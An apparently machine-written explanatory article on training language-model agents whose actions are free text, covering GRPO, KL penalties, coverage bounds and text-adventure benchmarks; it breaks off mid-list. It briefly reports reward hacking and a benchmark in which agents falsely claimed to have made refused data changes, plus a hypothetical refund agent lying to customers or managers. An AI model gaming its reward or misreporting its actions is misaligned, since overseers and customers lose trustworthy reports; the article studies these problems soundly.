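# Designing rewards for agents whose actions are free text

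## Rewards, actions and agents that write text

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error: the program tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed the method largely on games and control problems, where the possible moves fit on a short list. Around 2019, AI laboratories began applying it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and developers now use it to train agents that answer customers, run commands and write software. These agents act by writing text, and nobody can list all the possible texts in advance. Good texts may be so rare that an agent never finds one by trial and error, and the scoring method has to work for texts its designer never thought of.

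### The training loop

In a chess program, the *state* is the position on the board. An *action* is a legal move, and the *action space* is the set of all legal moves in that position, which has 20 moves at the start of a game and usually a few dozen later. The *policy* is the program's rule for choosing a move, which gives each legal move a probability. The *reward* is the number the program is trained to maximize, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The full record of one game is a *trajectory*. After many games, training raises the probability of moves from the games that went well and lowers the probability of moves from the rest.

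A language model fits the same loop. The state is the user's instruction plus whatever the model has written so far. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). A scorer gives the finished text a number, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes some of the things that change when the agent is a language model. A chess program can start from random play, but a language model starts from the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, which already writes fluent text. In the simplest setting, an episode is one prompt and one answer. The reward is also no longer a fixed part of the environment. The rules of chess determine who won, but for a language model somebody has to build the scorer, and it can be flawed.

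### What counts as one action

For a model that writes text, one action can mean a token, a whole response or a turn.

If the action is a token, the action space is the vocabulary, so a model has V options at each step, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Vocabularies vary in size, but 100,000 is a convenient round figure.

If the action is a whole response, every string is a separate action, and a vocabulary of V tokens gives V^L strings of length L. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, a 50-token reply to a customer is one of 10^250 possible strings. Reasoning models write much longer responses. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports allowing its model outputs of up to 32,768 tokens in the earlier part of training. With the same 100,000-token vocabulary, the number of possible strings of that length has more than 160,000 digits. Hong, Liu and colleagues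 (2026) point out in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* that a program therefore cannot go through all the actions and pick the one with the highest estimated value, as it could with a short list of moves.

A *turn* is one complete output of the agent, followed by a response from its environment, such as a search result or a customer's reply. Each turn has V^L possible strings, so a task of T turns has V^(LT) possible sequences of outputs, not counting the different responses the environment might give.

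The token definition makes the problem look small, and this is partly an illusion. The probability of a string *y* after a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

An action can be defined as one token or as a complete response. L choices among V tokens lead to the same V^L strings as one choice of a complete response. The model and the text it writes stay the same, and only the formal description of the task changes. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that treating a single response as one action makes the task a *contextual bandit*, in which the agent meets a situation, acts once and gets a score. Several turns make it a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential choice, because the environment changes between one action and the next.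 If each token is an action, the "next state" within a response is only the old text plus one token, and a single score at the end has to be spread over what may be thousands of steps. *Stratagem* (2026), a method for training models by self-play in games, defines its actions as complete responses for this reason.

The text an agent writes and the action it takes may not be the same. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a small language model to play two grid games, Snake and Frozen Lake. The model could write any reasoning it liked. A parser then extracted one of four moves (up, down, left or right) or marked the output as invalid, which reduced the reward by half a point. Every text therefore led to one of only five results, so in a task like this most differences between texts don't affect the action.

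*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) generalises the point. It splits an agent's actions into free text, which communicates, and structured actions, which call tools or alter the environment, and it treats free text as leaving the environment unchanged. That works for Snake, but it fails when a person reads the text and acts on it, because the message itself then has consequences. Such a message is a *free-text action*, a string that the agent composes itself and that no parser reduces to a handful of cases. Commands and programs that the agent writes are free-text actions too.

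### An agent that can write anything and issue refunds

For example, a shop might deploy a customer service agent that can send a customer any message and issue refunds. This resembles the retail tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), where the agent either calls a tool or sends a message at each turn, and another language model plays the customer. The agent there has 13 tools, six that read records and seven that change them, and it can send any message that can be written in a natural language.

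In one case from *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle upset users, a customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase and threatens bad reviews. The shop's policy allows 14 days. An untrained model repeated the policy every turn, left the simulated customer angrier, and scored −0.81. After training, the model acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was actually wrong, offered a remedy that the policy permits, and scored +0.38. No list of moves includes either reply, or the worse ones an agent might send, such as a promise of a refund that it never issues.

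### Learning from a group of attempts

How does a score change a model that can write 10^250 different replies? A widely used answer is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One update goes like this:

1. Give the current model the same prompt several times and let it make G separate attempts.
2. Score each attempt, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
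3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
5. Adjust the model so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more likely and the tokens of below-average attempts less likely.

The result of steps 3 and 4 is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an attempt did than the average of its group:

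$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. A clipping rule stops reinforcing a change in a token's probability once that change passes a set ratio, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict the reward from each token onwards. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the prediction instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

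DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 attempts. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and four of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. If none or all of them succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe for training on mathematics, therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

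Researchers disagree about the division in step 4. Without it, the lone success would have an advantage of 0.94 and each of the four successes 0.75, so most of the gap between 3.9 and 1.7 comes from the division. It gives extra weight to any question on which nearly all attempts agree, including easy ones where a single attempt out of 16 goes wrong. Some researchers drop it for that reason. But Lambert notes that dropping it also gives less weight to a hard question that one attempt finally solves, which may be the most useful question in the batch. Hu and colleagues object to the division because it removes a mathematical guarantee that training on single responses will converge to the best policy.

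For the refund agent, an attempt is a whole conversation. Dilkes and colleagues extended GRPO to long episodes in the most direct way, by giving every step the episode's total reward. If a conversation ends well, this rule makes every message the agent wrote in it more likely, including a clumsy second message.

### Keeping the policy near the base model

Training usually includes a counterweight, the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

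$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a reference model, usually the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To get the divergence, one takes the texts that the policy writes, computes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and averages. A policy that often writes what the base model would almost never write pays for it.

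The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to the texts on which the reward was reasonably accurate. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that when β is zero, nothing in the objective refers to the base model, and the policy may lose abilities that the reward does not measure.

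The ideal solution has an exact form, which is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference towards high-reward responses. If β = 0.1, a perfect reply earns 1 and almost everything else earns 0, the tilt multiplies the perfect reply's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling. If the base model wrote that reply once in 10,000 attempts, the ideal policy writes it roughly 70% of the time. If the base model gave it a probability of 10^−12, the ideal policy still writes it only about once in 45 million attempts, and a text with probability zero stays at zero. Real training does worse than the ideal because it learns only from texts it has sampled.

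The strength of the penalty varies widely. DeepSeekMath set the coefficient β to 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1 set it to 0.001. DeepSeek-R1's training also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model near its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Both train on mathematics and check answers against known solutions, which leaves less error in the score for the model to exploit. If the refund agent's base model already tends to placate angry customers with false promises, the penalty helps preserve that habit by keeping the agent near the base model.

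### Search and specification

Two difficulties have been in play so far, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The *search difficulty* is that good strings are rare among those the policy samples. GRPO can reinforce only strings that appear in the group it samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, began with 15.6% of its answers right on a 2024 mathematics competition and reached 77.9%. Scoring was easy throughout, since each problem had a known answer. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success about 93% of the time. If it solves the question once in 10,000 attempts, that figure falls to 0.16%, and nearly every group has no correct answer to reinforce.

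The *specification difficulty* is that the reward must give a sensible number to strings its designer never imagined. This difficulty is severe for the refund agent. The agent can easily write fluent, plausible replies to the customer at 35 days, but it is hard to decide what reward each reply should get.

Chess avoids both problems because a program can try every legal move in a position, and the rules determine the result of every finished game, however strange the play.

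More search can worsen the effects of a poorly specified reward. The more strings a policy tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well without being good, which training then reinforces. This is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training.

An obvious reward for the refund agent would compare the shop's database after the conversation with the database as it should be, but this can miss violations and false claims that leave the database unchanged. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 current models 41 office tasks, including refunds and credits, in a simulated company where a gateway blocked every attempt to change data. The records were therefore identical at the end of every run, and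 a reward based only on the database would have given an honest refusal and a lie the same score. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation and 290 contained a false claim, typically that the agent had made a change the gateway had just refused. In one refund task, a reply was wrong if it told the customer that the request had gone to Finance when nobody had sent it. Each task contained a trap, so the 40% does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

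The natural fix is to score the messages too. In τ²-bench, a task can require that the agent convey certain information, or that a written statement about the conversation be true. Someone has to write these checks for each task in advance, and even the policy behind them may not determine the correct answer. *DRIP-R* (2026), for example, builds its retail tasks around ambiguous return policies.

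Sadon and colleagues wrote patterns of misconduct for every task and had a person read every run that the patterns flagged, but they still met cases that their rules did not cover. In one, an agent sends a change and a message announcing it in the same turn, before it can know that the gateway will refuse the change. They ruled that this is not a false claim, but that announcing an action the agent never attempted is. Rulings made after a first version of the results turned 33 more runs into violations and raised the violation rate of one of the best models, Claude Opus 5.5, from 17% to 22%. They could regrade the runs, but in training the first score would already have changed the model.

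## Why a fixed list of moves makes learning easier

Text adventure games largely isolate the difficulty of search, because the player types free text but the scoring is built into the game. In *Zork I*, an early home computer game about hunting for treasure, the player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "open mailbox" and reads what happens. The player earns points for finding treasures and for putting them in a trophy case, up to a total of 350. Nobody has to design a reward for commands they did not foresee, so an agent that scores badly is failing to find good commands.

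### Text adventures with and without a list

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, software that lets learning agents play Zork and dozens of similar games. An agent that writes four-word commands from a 700-word vocabulary has 700⁴, or about 240 billion, to choose from. By the researchers' rough estimate, the game might recognize 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the game at a given moment. An agent choosing four words at random would then find such a command about once in 2.4 billion tries.

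Jericho narrows the choice in two stages. The first uses *templates*, which are commands with up to two blanks, such as "put _ in _". Jericho extracts the templates and the vocabulary from each game. A typical game has 200 templates and 700 words. Zork I has 237 templates and 697 words, which gives 237 × 697², or about 115 million, commands. That is about 2,000 times fewer than the number of four-word strings from the same vocabulary, but nearly all of the commands are still useless, such as "put north in leaflet".

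The second stage finds the *valid actions*, the commands that would change the game from where the player now stands. Jericho finds them by trying them out:

1. Save the game.
2. Identify the objects within reach, either from the nouns in the description or from the game's internal record of objects.
3. Fill a template with these objects and enter the command.
4. If the internal record changes, add the command to the list.
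5. Restore the saved game and try the next combination.

Jericho occasionally misses a valid action because a few changes don't show up in the record of objects. It also has to try many commands. With ten objects within reach, Zork's 237 templates allow up to 23,700 for a single position. But the resulting list of valid actions can be very short. At the start of Zork, the list has four entries: open the mailbox, or walk west, north or south.

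Hausknecht and colleagues compared two main learning agents. Both estimate a command's *Q-value*, the total future reward the agent can expect after giving it, with later rewards counting for less. The first agent, DRRN (deep reinforcement relevance network), receives the list of valid actions at every step. It estimates each command's value from the command and the description of the situation, then picks one at random, favouring those with high values. The second, TDQN (template deep Q-network), must compose its own commands. It estimates a value for every template and every word in the vocabulary, then fills the best template with the best words.

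Across more than thirty games, DRRN reached 10.7% of the maximum score on average and TDQN reached 6.1%. In Zork I they scored 32.6 and 9.9 points out of 350. A transcript of DRRN playing Zork shows roughly how much the list helped. The agent opened the mailbox, took a leaflet, walked round the house, opened a window and climbed in, which earned its first 10 points. This took six commands, each chosen from a list of four to six options. A player choosing at random would follow this exact route about once in 14,400 tries using those lists, but about once in 10^48 using all 115 million filled templates. Both figures underestimate the chance of getting into the house, because other routes lead there and some commands have synonyms, but correcting for this would not close such a large gap.

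Having more options also makes the value estimates worse. In this kind of learning, the agent updates the value of a command using the highest value it sees at the next position, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of four estimates will be about one standard deviation too high on average, and the highest of 697 about three. Hausknecht and colleagues saw TDQN overestimate more than DRRN and attributed this to the larger number of options.

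The agents differed in more than their use of the list, so the gap between 10.7% and 6.1% does not measure the list's effect. Hausknecht and colleagues advised against ranking their agents. DRRN trained on 1.6 million commands across 16 simultaneous copies of the game, while TDQN trained on one million in a single copy. DRRN evaluated each command as a whole, but TDQN evaluated its parts separately. If "take" was the best template and "north" the best word, TDQN would produce the meaningless command "take north". TDQN also learned from the list, through an extra training signal that favoured templates and words found in valid actions. The comparison is therefore between an agent that uses the list whenever it acts and one that learns from the list but must act without it.

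TDQN scored higher than DRRN in five of the games. In *Omniquest* it averaged 16.8 points to DRRN's 5, because many valid actions in that game share a template. Once an agent has found the right template, it has little left to search. Grouping similar actions can therefore work better than listing them one by one.

A short list also doesn't help if it leaves out necessary moves. One agent in the study chose at random from eleven stock commands, such as "north", "take all" and "yes". Its list was far shorter than TDQN's 115 million options, but it averaged only 1.8% completion across the games and scored nothing in most of them. Even a perfect list may fail when rewards are rare. None of the agents ever scored in *9:05*, a game that gives its only point at the end. Its shortest listed solution takes 22 commands, and with ten valid actions at each step, there would be 10^22 possible sequences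 of that length.

Researchers still use short lists of actions for these games. *PriorZero* (2026), which trains a language model alongside a learned model of the game, plays four Jericho games that each have between 12 and 55 possible actions, with Zork I having the most.

### How language models now play Zork

The 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. DRRN and TDQN started with almost no knowledge of the world. As Hausknecht and colleagues put it, they had no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it. Language models are trained on text that mentions chests, and Zork too. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* reports that models write valid commands for Zork with very little prompting. They don't need the template list, at least for grammar and common sense.

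Zork is still hard for language models. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, ran 40 games with chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, allowing up to 500 moves in each. The models averaged less than 10% of the points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of the 350. Detailed instructions from the game's manual did not help. ChatGPT kept returning to the mailbox to open it again. In one game, Claude dropped its lantern to mark a path through a maze, then later walked into a dark area without a light. Aiken (2026), in *zork-bench*, found similar results two months later. In 500 turns, most models collected a couple of treasures and discovered fewer than half the rooms, though people new to the game got no further in an hour.

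Models do far better with a manual, a map and a walkthrough. In Affine Layer's test, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 points with these aids. GPT-5.4 Pro, added in April 2026, almost finished the game, but it had died earlier and lost points it needed to reach the ending. Each model played only once, so luck may account for some of these results.

Newer models have since finished games that are harder or less familiar. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this to be the first recorded win by a language model. The model built its own software for playing and could consult the game's source code. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room adventure that a blogger wrote from scratch to test new models, so that none of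 them could have read a walkthrough of an old classic. Claude Opus 5 was the first to escape. (A larger benchmark, *TextQuests* (2025), uses 25 commercial text adventures.)

None of these models was trained on the game it played, so their scores don't show how well reinforcement learning would work on it. They do show how well a model can play before that training begins. DRRN needed 1.6 million commands and a list of valid actions to reach 9% of Zork's points, while Gerrits's chatbots reached roughly that level on their first try, though with longer games. Most of the chatbots' commands were sensible English that the game understood. Their mistakes were in planning, memory and what to carry, and a list of valid commands would not have prevented most of them, because it would still include harmful actions such as dropping the lantern.

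### When no attempt succeeds

Where the search starts matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing about the task from a group of attempts with identical rewards. Suppose each group has eight attempts, and each attempt earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

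| Success rate of one attempt | Share of groups that teach something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 provides any training signal, or one group per 1,000 attempts. At 20%, five groups in six do. Larger groups would help, but matching that share at the 0.1% rate would take nearly 1,800 attempts per group.

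Success rates easily become low when a task takes several turns. Suppose the refund agent must get ten messages right in a row, and each has a 50% chance of being right. It then succeeds in 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, of conversations. Raising the chance for each message to 85% would increase that to about 20%, giving the agent far more successes to learn from. A list that removes obviously bad moves can provide this moderate improvement at each turn. Partial credit would also make the search easier, because points for each good message would distinguish between conversations that all failed in the end. But somebody would then have to specify which messages deserve points.

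### Coverage and the cost of sampling

How much an agent needs to search depends on how often its base model already writes good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved this formally in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They treat a complete response as one action, and they count the number of responses the model generates separately from the number that are scored, which they call reward queries. The two numbers can differ because an algorithm may have the model generate a thousand responses and ask for scores on only two.

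The aim is to come close to the ideal policy for the objective with a KL penalty, which is the base model tilted towards high-reward responses. The *coverage coefficient* measures how far the base model is from that ideal:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π*_β is the ideal policy, π_ref is the base model, and "sup" means the largest value of the ratio over all prompts x and responses y. The coefficient is high when coverage is poor. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the base model to get a good one. In the earlier example, the base model writes a perfect reply once in 10,000 attempts. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes it about 69% of the time, so the coefficient is about 6,900.

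The coefficient also shows why a list helps. If an agent starts by choosing evenly among 100 listed moves, each has a probability of 1%. No policy can raise that above 100%, so the coefficient can't exceed 100. If the agent instead starts by choosing evenly among 10^250 strings, the coefficient can be as high as 10^250.

Foster and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the number of responses an algorithm must generate is at least

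$$T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\left\{\, C_{\text{cov}},\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \right\}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward. This is a worst-case result. On the hardest problems of the kind they study, no algorithm that obtains its text by sampling can do better, however cleverly it chooses what to score.

The second term is a ceiling that comes from the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the ideal policy never multiplies a response's probability by more than exp(R_max/β). For a maximum reward of 1, that limit is the earlier 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.04, the value DeepSeekMath used. The ceiling also helps less than it seems to, because a perfect reply with a base probability of 10^−12, as in the earlier example, stays rare even in the ideal policy. An algorithm can therefore meet its target without ever finding that reply.

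Reward queries behave differently. One earlier algorithm, XPO, needs a number of them proportional to at most

$$\frac{d^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, ε is how far the result may fall short of the ideal, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Coverage does not appear in this formula at all. To see how that is possible, imagine that the quality of a refund agent's reply depends on only three features: whether it follows the shop's policy, whether it acknowledges the customer's anger and whether it offers a permitted remedy. The reward is a weighted sum of the three. A few scored replies with different combinations of features are enough to work out the weights, even if none of them is good. The algorithm then knows which combination it wants. But it still has to produce a reply that has it, and if the base model almost never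 writes one, it has to generate a great many replies and throw nearly all of them away.

XPO keeps the number of reward queries low by adding a bonus to the training objective for informative responses. Nobody had shown that this objective can be optimised in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues therefore designed another algorithm, SpannerSampling, which generates many responses from the base model and selects which ones to score. It needs few reward queries, and its computation grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. They also prove that a broad class of methods that only adjust the training objective can't achieve both few queries and efficient computation.

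Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time is even more efficient, because efficiency then depends on the coverage of single tokens. If the ideal policy gives each of 50 tokens twice the probability that the base model does, the probability ratio is 2 for one token but 2^50, or about 10^15, for the whole response. DRRN had a similar advantage because it chose from a short list at each step instead of choosing all of a game's commands at once.

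The theorem rests on assumptions that real training does not meet exactly. Foster and colleagues study *linear softmax* policies, which multiply the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, then rescale the results to sum to one. A network fits this description if training changes only its last layer. They cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models works in a similar way, and they present the linear case as a starting point. They also assume that the algorithm can represent the ideal policy, and that scores, though noisy, are right on average. This last assumption removes the specification difficulty, so for the refund agent, the theorem covers only how hard it is to find a good reply, given a scorer that can identify one.

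### Long answers and short lists

The number of possible strings doesn't determine how hard learning is. Mathematics is one of reinforcement learning's great successes, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement showed, even though an answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which the company built with pre-training and reinforcement learning, scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems.

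This is possible because the base models already solved some of the problems, so groups of attempts contained successes, and because an automatic check that looks only at the final answer accepts an immense number of different texts. Letting a model add a paragraph of explanation multiplies the number of strings it could write, but doesn't necessarily make correct answers rarer among those it does write. Learning depends on the share of the model's probability that falls on good responses, and once a model has learned to write, the number of possible strings, V^L, is a very poor guide to that share.

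A short list doesn't guarantee a good search either. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) mainly tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a game with up to 20 coloured buttons. Each button pays out a random amount around its own average, and the model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. A sensible player tries every button before settling on one. When the models could reason in writing first, the smallest tried only four of ten buttons on average, and the larger two tried about 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45% of them.

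The main cause was *greediness*: the models settled on the best button they had found so far. The smallest model also showed *frequency bias*, tending to repeat the most common action in its history whether or not that action earned a reward. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repetitions of one button, this model chose that button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it remained greedy even when it could work out which button to try. When asked to carry out a standard method that balances trying new options against using good ones, it got 87% of the calculations right, but it still mostly pressed the best button it had already tried and far less often the one its own calculation favoured.

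A refund agent with these habits might learn that an apology and a voucher calm most customers, and never find out whether asking what went wrong works better. Although its 13 tools would be easy to list, having the list would not make the agent try them.

Reinforcement learning reduced the problem but didn't solve it. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried had risen from 40% to about half. Adding one point of reward for each button it had not yet tried raised the share to 70%. Making the models try every button at the start also improved their results greatly, which suggests that they could use the information once they had it. In another experiment, the same small model learned tic-tac-toe. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 would mean winning every game, but to play well it needed the legal moves listed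 in its prompt, even though the board has only nine squares.

The strongest current models explore far better than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, in a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.82%. Developers who train a small model therefore still have reason to follow Schmied and colleagues' suggestion to give a new agent only a few tools at first.

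## Reducing the choices: lists, filters and groups of similar actions

If the refund agent could only choose among a dozen approved replies, its designer could score every reply by hand, and the agent could try each one many times. Search and specification would both be easy, as long as the list included a good reply for every customer. Most designs give up some of this control for flexibility by filtering a longer list, having a language model draft the list, or letting the agent write freely and counting similar texts as the same action.

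### Menus and tool schemas

A fixed menu restricts the agent most. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) calls an action space *choice-based* when the agent only ranks commands that somebody else wrote. A menu suits a task whose useful actions are few and known in advance, such as passing a complaint to one of five departments. It works badly for replying to customers, because the designer would have to foresee every complaint.

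A *tool schema* names the tools and the arguments each tool takes, and it can limit an argument to certain values. Suppose the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a reason. With three orders, five permitted amounts and six reason codes, the agent has 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 possible calls, which a program could check one by one. If a 50-token text field replaces the reason code, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the agent has 15 × 10^250 possible calls. The schema still guarantees that each call has the right format, but the content of the text field is a free-text action.

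How much this matters depends on whether anyone reads the reason field. If the software stores the reason and nobody reads it, only 15 of those calls differ in a way that matters. If a manager reads the reason before approving the refund, the wording can determine whether the shop pays it, and the agent can lie in that field.

Some tools accept almost any text. A tool that sends messages takes the message as its argument, and a tool that runs programs takes any program. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agents moving from fixed function calls towards scripts that they write themselves. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of how many different things an agent can do.

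Free text also makes actions harder to score. *ARC* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents that is unrelated to the ARC-AGI games, gives a call full marks only if the tool, the argument names and every argument value match a reference call. This works for order numbers, but it would deny full marks to a refund call whose reason is "kettle arrived broken" if the reference has "item damaged in transit". For free-text answers, *ARC* uses a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. Designers who want exact checks should use codes instead of text fields wherever possible.

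### Learning which actions to leave out

Some lists of actions are long, but most of the entries are useless, and an agent can learn which ones to ignore. Zork rejects a bad command immediately, for instance by replying that there is no tree to climb, whereas the reward for a good command may come many moves later. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) used these rejections as a second training signal. One network estimated the Q-value of each command, and another predicted which commands the game would reject. The agent then chose only among the remaining commands.

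A filter shouldn't throw out a good command after one unlucky failure. This one removes command *a* in situation *s* only if

$$\hat\theta_a^{\top} x(s) - \sqrt{\beta\, x(s)^{\top} M_a^{-1} x(s)} > \ell$$

Here x(s) is a list of numbers that describes the situation, and θ̂_a holds weights learned for that command, so the first term is the predicted chance of rejection. The square root is a safety margin, and β sets its size. The matrix M_a records the situations in which the agent has tried the command, so the margin shrinks with experience. The threshold ℓ was 0.6 in the experiments. If the predicted chance of rejection is 0.9 and the margin is 0.4, the difference is 0.5, below the threshold, so the command stays. Once the margin falls to 0.2, the difference is 0.7 and the command is removed.

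Zahavy and colleagues prove that, if a weighted sum of this kind really does predict the rejections, the rule very probably never removes a valid command. The agent also tries a bad command in the same situation at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times, where u is the lowest rejection rate among bad commands. With the experiments' β of 0.5 and commands that the game always rejects, that is about 13 tries. (The proof needs β to grow slowly over time, so the true limit is looser.)

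Subtracting points for each rejected command would be simpler, but the agent would still have to try every bad command to learn its long-run value. In a worst-case estimate, the number of tries wasted on each one grows as 1/(1 − γ)^5, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. At γ = 0.99, this term equals 10 billion.

The filter worked well on a small part of Zork. In a quest to find a troll, the agent had 215 commands, of which 200 were "take" followed by the name of an object. It did about as well as an agent with a hand-picked list of 35 commands, and much better than one with no filter. In the whole game, learning to ignore useless commands did not make up for starting with a much longer list. With 131 commands from a tutorial, the agent reached 39 points after a million steps. With 1,227 commands, it reached 16, and another million steps did not raise its score. (These are the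 best scores within each training run, averaged over runs, so they aren't comparable with DRRN's 32.6.)

The filter learns separate weights for each command, so it can't work on 10^250 possible replies. It also removes only actions that the environment rejects. A shop's software would reject a refund for an order that doesn't exist, but it might well pay a customer who isn't entitled to a refund. Sorting actions by the harm they do requires a different signal.

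### Letting a language model write the list

Two years later, in *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used a language model to propose the commands. Their model, CALM, was based on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (2019). GPT-2 alone failed to write commands that the games could parse, so they trained it further on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 other games. At each step, CALM proposed 30 commands. A small classifier removed those the game would probably reject, and DRRN, the agent that had earlier relied on Jericho's list of valid actions, learned to choose among the rest.

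Across 28 games, this agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score without access to the game's internal state, compared with 13.0% for DRRN with Jericho's list. In eight games it beat both agents that used Jericho's help. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM left out valid but pointless commands that no person would type, such as "throw egg at sword".

The average score rose from 5.6% with ten proposals to 9.6% with 20, but was 9.2% with 40. The ten most likely commands were mostly simple ones like "east", so a short list tended to leave out more complex commands like "open case with key". An agent that picked at random from the 30 proposals scored 1.8%, so most of the trained agent's score came from learning which proposal to choose.

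An agent that can only choose from proposals will never use a command that the proposer leaves out. Yao and colleagues checked whether this held their agent back. The best scores it reached during training averaged 14.7%, well above its final 9.4%. So the proposals had included enough good commands for much better play, but the agent didn't learn to repeat its successes.

Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) did better without a language model in *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*. During training, their agent sometimes replaced its own command with a random one from Jericho's list. At test time it composed every command itself. The agent had fewer than two million parameters and averaged 33% of the maximum score over ten games, against 15% for CALM. This approach suits a designer who can list valid actions in a simulator but not where the agent will work.

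### A list that shrinks during training

Like the models that left many of the coloured buttons untried, a model that sees a list of every legal chess move may still propose the same favourite eight times in a row, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, deal with this by writing the list of allowed moves into the prompt and shortening it. (VAM stands for verbalized action masking.) For each position, training goes like this:

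1. Ask a chess engine to score every legal move. The score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw.
2. Put all the legal moves in the prompt and sample a group of answers.
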